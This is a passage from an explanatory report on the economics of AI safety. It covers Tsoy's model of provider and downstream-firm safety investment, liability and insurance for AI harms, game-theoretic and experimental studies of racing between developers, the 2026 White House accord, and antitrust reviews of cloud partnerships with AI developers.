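### Tsoy's model of a provider and its business customers

Many people use a language model through another company's product, so their safety depends on two companies' investments. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this case mathematically. One provider sells access to several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider bears none of that cost directly. Each participant maximises its own profit, in four stages:

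1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, measured by the number of training examples it collects for that purpose.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Tsoy solves the model from the last stage backwards, because each participant anticipates what will follow. In the bargaining, the provider and a firm divide what they gain compared with having no deal, and they treat the other firms' fees as fixed. The provider's share rises with its bargaining power.

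Safety affects a firm through c, the cost of supplying one unit of its product:

c = a + b/n^β

In this formula, n is the amount of safety data and a is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model. The term b/n^β is the extra cost from imperfect training, and β sets how quickly it falls as the data grows. For example, if a is $1, b is $0.60 and β is 0.5, a unit costs $1.06 with 100 examples, $1.03 with 400 and $1.015 with 1,600. Halving the extra cost takes four times as much data, so more training eventually costs a firm more than it saves. A firm's own examples count in full towards n. The provider's examples count for less because they are less relevant to the firm's task, but they help every firm at once.

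Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Safety training lowers a firm's costs, which lets it sell more, partly by taking sales from rivals. Suppose a travel agency spends $10 million on safety and earns $12 million more, of which $5 million comes out of its rivals' profits. The agency is $2 million better off, but the industry as a whole is $3 million worse off. Every agency has the same reason to spend. With five firms, β at 0.5 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for about 76% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

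Tsoy also calculates the investment that maximises "market welfare", which is the industry's profit plus consumers' gains from the product. With the same numbers, the firms invest about 5% less than this, and they would invest more than it only if their products were more alike. Even this measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. In the model, competition also weakens each firm's incentive to lower its costs, because more competitors mean fewer sales for each firm.

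The provider may invest too little in safety because it gains from safety only through fees. Suppose it could spend $20 million on training that would save ten firms $3 million each, or $30 million in total. A provider with half the bargaining power would recover only $15 million, so it doesn't do the training. All ten firms would gain if they jointly paid the provider $25 million for the training, but they bargain one at a time, and only after the provider has made its decision.

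The shortfall can be large. For example, a provider might have half the bargaining power and charge each firm its running costs plus a fixed fee, with 10,000 of the provider's examples worth 100 of the firm's own. If the firms also do some training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that this provider invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. It invests even less if it charges by the token, as OpenAI does. The finished product is no less safe in this case, because each firm adds enough training to reach the same target whatever the provider does. But effort is wasted because many firms repeat work that the provider could have done once.

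Tsoy then considers minimum safety standards. A minimum for the finished product changes nothing if firms already exceed it. If it is above their current level, the firms do more safety work and the provider does at least as much as before. A minimum for the provider's model makes the provider do more. Firms may then do less, but never so much less that total safety falls. If the provider's minimum is below the firms' own target, it only changes who does the work, which can still save money. Very strict standards could lead firms to give up the model or the provider to leave the market. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, weak safety rules could backfire. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to a more detailed treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

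Tsoy offers a theory but doesn't test it on data from real companies. It assumes that regulators enforce standards perfectly and that the firms are alike. It covers small errors that become predictably rarer with more training data and excludes catastrophic risks, so it doesn't show whether a provider would pay to stop its model from helping someone build a weapon. The assumption that accidents don't hurt the provider's reputation fits a company whose model is used under a travel agency's brand, but not OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT under its own name.

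An appendix drops the assumption that the provider has no liability. If the law moves some existing liability from the firms to the provider, investment in safety stays the same, because the provider passes the cost back to them through higher fees. New liability raises investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the new cost may reduce everyone's profits so much that they invest less in safety.

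### Making the company pay

Liability law can turn an external cost into one the company has to count. An essay in Noema recommends this: "Make AI companies pay for the harm they cause." In the delay example, the company already stands to lose $2 billion, so courts would only have to make it pay a little more than $3 billion of the $20 billion in harm to others. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI (2025) argued that the case for liability is especially strong for harm to outsiders, who cannot negotiate a contract with the developer beforehand, and for extreme risks, where nobody knows enough yet to write detailed rules.

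Victims first have to prove their case. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing law is adequate, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice when developers don't fully disclose how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread among the developer, the business that built the application, the organisation that deployed it and the user. If victims recovered a tenth of the $20 billion, the incident would cost the company $4 billion in all. The delay would then be worth $80 million to the company, and it would still release the model.

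The company also has to be able to pay. If a court awarded the full $20 billion against a company with only $3 billion, it could lose no more than $3 billion. The delay would be worth $60 million to it, and it would again go ahead. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout asked which developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion, which he takes to be the most that insurers could cover for one company. He concluded that Microsoft and Alphabet could, while OpenAI might need more money from investors after the accident. OpenAI's valuation has since risen about fourfold, but a serious accident could frighten investors just when the company needed them.

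Financial weakness can affect safety in another way. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company more likely to fail from poor profits than from lawsuits cuts safety spending to survive. A company threatened mainly by lawsuits may spend more on safety than is efficient. Trout also cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies with low profit margins. On this reasoning, OpenAI has a weaker financial incentive to be careful than Google.

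Trout himself doubts that companies' limited ability to pay for accidents is the main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for market share and to founders' overconfidence. If he is right, even a well-designed liability rule would change less than the delay example suggests.

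Lawmakers can also limit what a company has to pay. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, caps penalties at $1 million. OpenAI took in that much about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill that would limit liability for the largest accidents. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444*, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have to publish safety and transparency reports. The harms covered include death or serious injury to at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for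 catastrophic AI harm* (2026). If the incident in the delay example qualified, and a court did not consider it reckless to skip the month of testing, the company would not be liable to the victims.

The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would remove liability for the accidents that market pressure does least to prevent. The Institute for Law & AI considers such exemptions risky while nobody knows how large the dangers are or how well safeguards work. In the bill's defense, it would reward developers for publishing information that outsiders currently lack. Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, which would require developers to publish safety plans and make them liable for certain serious harms to children. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill OpenAI supported was unlikely to pass.

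### What insurers can and cannot do

Insurance can make a distant and uncertain loss affect a company's budget now. Suppose the company in the delay example is liable for the full $20 billion and has to insure against it. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, a fair premium is $800 million if the chance of an incident is 4%, and $400 million if the delay lowers it to 2%. The delay costs $100 million and saves $400 million in premiums, so the company delays. It has this incentive even if it could not have paid the $20 billion itself.

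Insurance works only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. If the premium is $800 million either way, the company again counts only its own $2 billion loss and skips the delay. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

Car insurance shows how well the arrangement can work. Insurers fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains. Pedestrians have no say in which car a driver buys, but the insurer pays if the car hits one. Insurers pay more in claims if they underestimate the danger and lose customers if they overestimate it. Companies also adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and those practices can then become industry standards, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI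 Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* from the think tank CSIS.

Many insurers are now trying to avoid AI risks altogether. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form, The Decoder reported. A lawyer interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said that insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure". A business left uninsured by these exclusions has more reason to choose a reliable model, but it may decide not to use one at all.

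Developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, although one source said the figure was significantly lower. Its sources agreed that this was far too little for the copyright claims against the company. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle such claims. The full $300 million would cover 1.5% of the harm to others in the delay example.

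Insurers hesitate to cover AI largely because they lack reliable data on AI accidents to predict future losses, as EconoFact explains. They had the same difficulty with cyberattacks. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) recounts how cyber insurance became easier to buy, and insurers' security advice improved, as insurers learned from more attacks. This is encouraging for common AI failures but less so for catastrophes, because insurers would have comparable data only after several had happened. A flaw in one widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of businesses at once, while insurers rely on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year.

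Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI risks in a way that makes developers safer. Trout is more hopeful, but only if governments intervene. He proposes that the law require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. That insurer could pay for safety research that benefits them all, and it would have no stake in which of them won the most customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, since the developer would then be insuring itself. Trout's employer sells AI insurance and could gain from the requirement, though his argument doesn't depend on who provides the cover.

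Even under a compulsory scheme, insurers could cover only about $20 billion. Above that, the government is in practice the insurer of last resort, because it will probably help the victims of a disaster whether or not anyone has paid for that protection. Trout has suggested elsewhere that governments charge developers a premium for it in advance, based on the risk each one creates.

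## How racing against rivals affects safety

A race rewards whoever finishes first, so each company gains from speed even if all would gain from going slower. Care that takes time puts a company at a disadvantage. A laboratory that files for a patent a month after its rival, for example, may get nothing, however good its work. In ordinary competition on price and quality, a later arrival can still succeed, as when a bakery opens a month after its rival and wins customers with better bread. Such competition can favour care, and in Tsoy's model it led firms to spend more on safety than was best for the industry's profits.

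Developers of language models compete partly as in an ordinary market and partly as in a race. Customers compare prices and answers, and a lead can disappear within months, as OpenAI's did after it launched GPT-5. But a lead at the right moment attracts investment, and an early lead could also widen if models come to do most of the research on their successors. The longer a lead lasts and the more it is worth, the more the market resembles a race.

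### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and an accident would destroy the prize for both. Each company can be careful or fast. If both are careful, there is no accident and each wins half the time, so each expects 50. If only one is fast, there is a 10% chance of an accident, and the fast company wins 80% of the time when there isn't one. The fast company then expects 72 (80% of 90% of 100) and the careful one expects 18. If both are fast, neither has an advantage and the chance of an accident is 20%, so each expects 40.

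If its rival is careful, a company gets 72 by choosing speed and 50 by being careful, and if its rival is fast, it gets 40 by choosing speed and 18 by being careful. Both companies therefore choose speed and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither company is reckless or mistaken about the danger. Promising to be careful doesn't solve it, because a company that believes its rival's promise gains 22 by breaking its own.

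Now suppose the technology is more dangerous, with an accident risk of 40% if one company is fast and 70% if both are.

| | Risks of 10% and 20% | Risks of 40% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One fast, one careful | 72 for the fast, 18 for the careful | 48 for the fast, 12 for the careful |
| Both fast | 40 each | 15 each |

With the higher risks, a company does better to be careful if its rival is careful (50 against 48) and fast if its rival is fast (15 against 12). The situation is therefore stable when both companies are careful and expect each other to be, but it is also stable when both are fast. A company that is unsure what its rival will do should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the rival will be. If the risk with two fast companies rose above 76%, being careful would be better whatever the rival did. So a danger to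 the companies themselves can stop a race, but may not if it is too mild.

These payoffs include only what the companies stand to lose. If an accident also cost outsiders 1,000, racing at the lower risks would cost the two companies a combined 20 and outsiders 200. The payoffs also leave out what customers lose by waiting.

### When racing persists

This way of thinking about AI goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. They showed that the value of finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Each developer in their model decides only once, so it cannot respond to what its rivals do later.

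Real companies can respond to each other, and this may make restraint easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change their speed at any moment. A September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic prompted their work. He proposed to "pace the frontier" by slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether companies that care only about profit would ever slow down without government involvement.

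In their model, a safety threshold represents the state of safety research. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the companies can develop AI at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below the threshold. Once that company passes it, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can grow as the company moves further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

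The companies race when going above the threshold carries little danger and pace themselves when it carries a lot. When they pace themselves, the leader pauses if it gets too far ahead of safety, and companies that are level advance only as fast as the threshold does. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself, as in the riskier version of the two-company game. Faster progress in safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast progress in safety doesn't remove the possibility of a race.

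When the danger is low, the companies may prefer to keep racing. Suppose their profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both kept pace with safety, and the risk above the threshold is constant. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that two companies starting level with the threshold are better off racing together as long as the risk of disaster is below 5% a year. A 5% annual risk adds up to about 39% over ten years. A regulator who let the companies jointly choose what was best for them would therefore get a race that almost nobody else would accept. The result assumes that a disaster costs the companies only their profits. They would be more willing to keep pace with safety if they also counted the losses of others.

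Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The longer this lag, the larger the lead it can build by secretly speeding up before its rival notices and does the same.

### Gan's calculation

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the effect of racing. The paper models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. A company that uses less compute for capability reaches each dangerous stage later, when it has learned more about safety. It also spends longer with risky models, but in Gan's main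 scenario the extra knowledge matters more.

The calculation shows how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept the delay. Gan measures the danger as a hazard that accumulates each month, and the total over the period determines the probability of a catastrophe.

1. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. A company that speeds up endangers its rivals as much as itself, but it counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total. Gan calls this the hazard externality.
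2. Companies prefer to earn money sooner. This makes each month saved worth 0.25% of what a company expects to earn.
3. Half of the industry's value is a prize that only one company wins. A year's head start over two level rivals raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to 55%. At the margin, each month saved is worth another 2.5%.
4. A racing company therefore gains 2.75% from each month it saves. Because it counts only a third of the hazard, it accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by at least three times as much, or about 8.3 percentage points.
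5. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, all three arrive together and one of them wins the prize anyway. The industry counts the whole hazard, so a cut of 0.25 points is enough.

Companies that race one another therefore demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month of delay as they would if they decided together. The table shows the outcomes Gan calculates.

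| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
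| A common rule that may delay arrival by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule allows more capability research than it seems to, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do. By the end of the 69 months, 0.06% of a company's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start.

Adding companies makes the race faster because each company takes into account a smaller fraction of the shared danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. Gan assumes here that adding a company doesn't change the total danger at a given speed. If each new company instead adds its own danger, individual companies may slow down, but the overall risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

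In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, so companies would no longer compete for the prize. Each company's research would also advance everyone's models, so each would bear the full danger that its research adds. Real companies fall short of this because they delay publication and keep some work private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. It covers the danger of losing control over AI, but not the danger that criminals might use what the companies publish.

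One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06%, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Gan's formulas imply that the restrained company's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth. Each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles, because they are safer and have one fewer competitor. Slowing down alone thus mostly benefits others, and the restrained company would gain by speeding up again.

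### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% figure is an input to the scenario, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not Gan's own estimate. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, but one would expect those to be lower because they don't assume development at full speed. When Gan starts from 25% instead, racing still raises the risk, by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

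The cause of the race also becomes less clear. The contest's measured contribution depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first, because each makes the other worse. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the added risk in the 75% scenario and 44% in the 25% scenario. Below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality alone would make companies race harder than Gan assumes, so a prize is no longer necessary to explain the race in the model.

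The speed of the race is also an assumption. Gan supposes that racing companies spend 50% of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, then sets how strongly the prize depends on speed to match. Of the two times compared, 18 months and 69 months, only the 69 is therefore a finding. The 50% is plausible, since about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025, but OpenAI might spend that much simply because better models sell better. If a head start counted for half as much in the model, racing companies would spend 8% of their compute on research and the risk would be 49%. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth in this market.

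In the model, compute used to serve customers earns nothing. In reality, a company that moves chips from customers to research has a reason to go slower because it loses sales, but also a reason to go faster because a better AI model may bring in more sales later. It's hard to tell which effect is larger, and the answer could differ between OpenAI and Google because they pay for research so differently.

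Gan assumes that each company fixes its research share for the whole period, and this may be his most important assumption. It means a company cannot reward a rival for holding back or punish it for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh let companies do both and find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. The companies in Gan's model keep racing at a 75% risk of catastrophe partly because they can't react to each other. His conclusion that private incentives favour speed seems sound, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

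### An experiment with an artificial race

These models assume that companies calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behave in a simulated race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

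Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff, earning 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe development. The participant who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and participants who tied split it. But a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

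The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The difference between the two groups was practically zero (a standardised effect of 0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). The 10% group, which the researchers added later, apparently chose Unsafe more often than the other two, with effects of 0.34 and 0.32, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

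The payoffs suggest why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a participant who also always chooses Safe earns 9 units and half the prize, or 59 in total. A participant who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, this carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the participant can expect about 99 units. A single Unsafe choice is almost as attractive in the 90% group as in the 60% group.

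The claim in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers did not plan in advance. The clearest pattern was that people copied their opponents. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. But in the planned analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the odds ratio was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

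The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both participants had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one analysis (p = 0.048) and by about a fifth in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Also, the setback could affect only participants who won or tied, so a participant who was sure to lose did not risk it by choosing Unsafe.

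Little of this carries over directly to companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. The danger fell only on the person who took the risk, while the main worry about AI is danger to others. Companies also have to consider regulators, boards and their reputations over many years. The finding most likely to apply is that people tend to copy a rival's risks. Some developers' safety frameworks allow something similar, with clauses that let them loosen safeguards when a rival does.

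### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft was not among the signatories. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". Each company agreed to four layers of control:

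- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though its text leaves room for later legislation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and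 a signatory, calls the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. The companies have since set a December 31 deadline for hiring outside auditors and January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each company still gains as much from arriving early. The audits might still push companies to do more safety work. If all three companies in his model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they would put the other 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%.

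Gan presents the fall to 54% as a disappointment, but it is slightly larger than the fall that one company could achieve by almost stopping. An agreement that leaves the race as fast as before could therefore still be worth having. The difficulty is that the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research. Auditors may also struggle to judge what they find, since AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

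Audits could also help in a way that Gan's model cannot capture. If secrecy about internal models makes restraint harder, letting outsiders see those models might make it easier. This would work only if rivals learned what the auditors see, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. Anthropic plans to go further by giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's and letting them report incidents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That minimum is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

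### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics reply that talk of a race helps to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined this rhetoric in a 2018 paper, which Fernández Domingos and Han cite among work warning that such rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible development.

In the two-company game, the critics would be right under the higher accident risks, where a company should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be careful. An executive who puts the chance at 70% will choose care. After a year of hearing that the rival will do anything to win, the same executive may put it at 50% and choose speed, and the rival will then take this as proof that the race was real all along. With the lower risks, talk makes no difference, because speed is the better choice whatever the rival does. Better rhetoric can therefore prevent a race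 only where the companies already have something to gain from mutual restraint.

Companies also have a motive to believe that a race is unavoidable, because the belief excuses a choice that makes them money. Gan's result weakens this excuse. In his model, one company's restraint cuts the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points even though its rivals keep racing. A company could answer that it is more careful than its rivals, so if it dropped out, someone worse would win. That would be a serious reason to stay in if it were true, but every company in a race can make the same claim, and Gan's model can't test it because all the companies in it are alike.

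Public statements can also encourage companies to slow down. After Amodei called for slower development, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort. This may have made each company more confident that the others would hold back, but it is weak evidence of what any of them would do alone. In both versions of the game, a company does better when all companies are careful than when all of them rush, so even a company that would never slow down first has reason to support a joint slowdown. Some critics also suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies' profits. Competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves.

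### How rivalry can reward safety

Rivalry can also slow companies down. A company that speeds up today may cause its rival to speed up tomorrow, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can give both a reason to go slowly now. Neither company needs to be altruistic for this to work, but each must be able to tell in time that the other has sped up.

Customers can reward safety more directly. At the signing of the accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned". Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow the adoption of AI. To include this effect in the game, we can keep the lower accident risks but assume that buyers can see which company is careful and prefer it, so that a fast company beats a careful one only 55% of the time instead of 80%. Against a careful rival, speed then yields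 49.5 and care yields 50. Against a fast rival, speed yields 40 and care yields 40.5. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so the race ends without any agreement or regulation.

The best commercial argument for leaving developers to compete is that buyers reward safer products, and even a fairly modest preference for safety is enough for this to work. Several developers added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 while competing hard, which shows at least that competition had not eliminated all precautions, though not that it prompted the safeguards. But buyers can reward only the precautions they can see, so a company that spends a month on testing they never notice falls a month behind its rivals.

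## Market power and fair competition

Market power is a company's ability to raise prices, worsen terms or shut out rivals without losing most of its customers. Suppose a chatbot company has 100 subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $8 to serve, so it makes $1,200 a month after those costs. If it raises the price to $22 and ten subscribers leave, it makes $1,260 and can keep the higher price, so it has some market power. If 40 leave, it makes $840 and has to lower the price again.

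A large company can have little market power. OpenAI cut prices aggressively while its revenue almost tripled in a year, which a company with captive customers has little reason to do. Microsoft is far larger than OpenAI, yet users can switch from its search engine, Bing, to Google in seconds.

Market power is hard to tell from the success of a better product, because customers stay in both cases and the difference shows only when the product gets worse or more expensive. Google relies on this distinction in its appeal against an American ruling that it illegally monopolised search. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues, as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The principle is hard to dispute, but a product can become better because its maker shut rivals out. A search engine improves by learning from what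 people type and click, so a company that pays to receive most of the queries may end up with the best search engine partly because its rivals had too few to learn from. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) makes this kind of argument, contending that Google's control of search defaults deprived rivals of the means to compete effectively.

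### Where the power could come from

One possible source of market power is compute, because few companies can supply chips and data centres on the scale that a leading developer needs. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), raised the possibility that a cloud company would limit other developers' access to compute to favour its partner. So far OpenAI has been able to buy compute from several cloud companies. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had cloud deals with Amazon and Google even before its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft formally ended.

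Default placement is another source of market power. A default is the product people get unless they change a setting, such as the search engine behind a phone's search box. Microsoft has a similar advantage with Copilot, which appears inside Word and Excel. To win over a business that already pays for Office, a rival has to persuade staff to open a separate program and managers to pay a separate bill, so its assistant might have to be much better.

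Investments can also bind a developer to a supplier. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $8 billion of it on the investor's cloud. If those services cost $5 billion to provide, the investor has paid a net $7 billion for shares that would cost anyone else $10 billion. Investors without data centres can't get that discount, and competing cloud companies lose a large customer.

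FTC staff called this "circular spending". One cloud company in the study listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for the partnership. Another noted that if its partner failed, it could resell the capacity or use it internally. At least one company had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate decisions, but the documents suggested to the staff that several companies saw the two as linked.

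The sums have grown since then. In April 2026, Amazon announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years (陆, 2026, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*). Google has a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which it holds a minority stake (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is about 3% of Alphabet's $568 billion order backlog, so circular deals of this kind don't explain most of Google's growth.

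These deals could also increase competition. OpenAI and Anthropic might never have challenged Google without money and chips from larger companies. Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Rima Alaily, made this defence when the FTC published its study, telling BNN Bloomberg (2025) that the partnership had "enabled one of the most successful AI startups in the world". That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the startup needed an exclusive contract as well as the money.

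### What exclusivity gave Microsoft

Under the agreements in force until January 2025, OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, and Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) says the exclusivity helped boost Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom.

These partnerships can also give the larger company information about its partner. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company could see its partner's weekly revenue trends, and that one described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another partnership in effect prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own before offering it on the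 partner's cloud. Because the published version does not identify which company did what, these findings are not evidence against Microsoft in particular. They show how a supplier could learn which of a developer's products sell best and then build a competing one.

The staff were concerned that the partnerships might restrict other developers' access to compute and skilled engineers, make it costly for a developer to change cloud companies, and give cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked. They made no finding that anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was more pointed, saying that such partnerships could "create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Two of the five commissioners did not fully agree with the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

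The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a possible merger in December 2023. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and then taken him back weeks earlier, and the CMA opened the review because Microsoft might have helped secure his return. The CMA worried that Microsoft could keep rivals from using OpenAI's models in markets where Microsoft was already strong, such as cloud computing and office software. But the CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had recently gained more control over OpenAI. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it, and the CMA closed the case.

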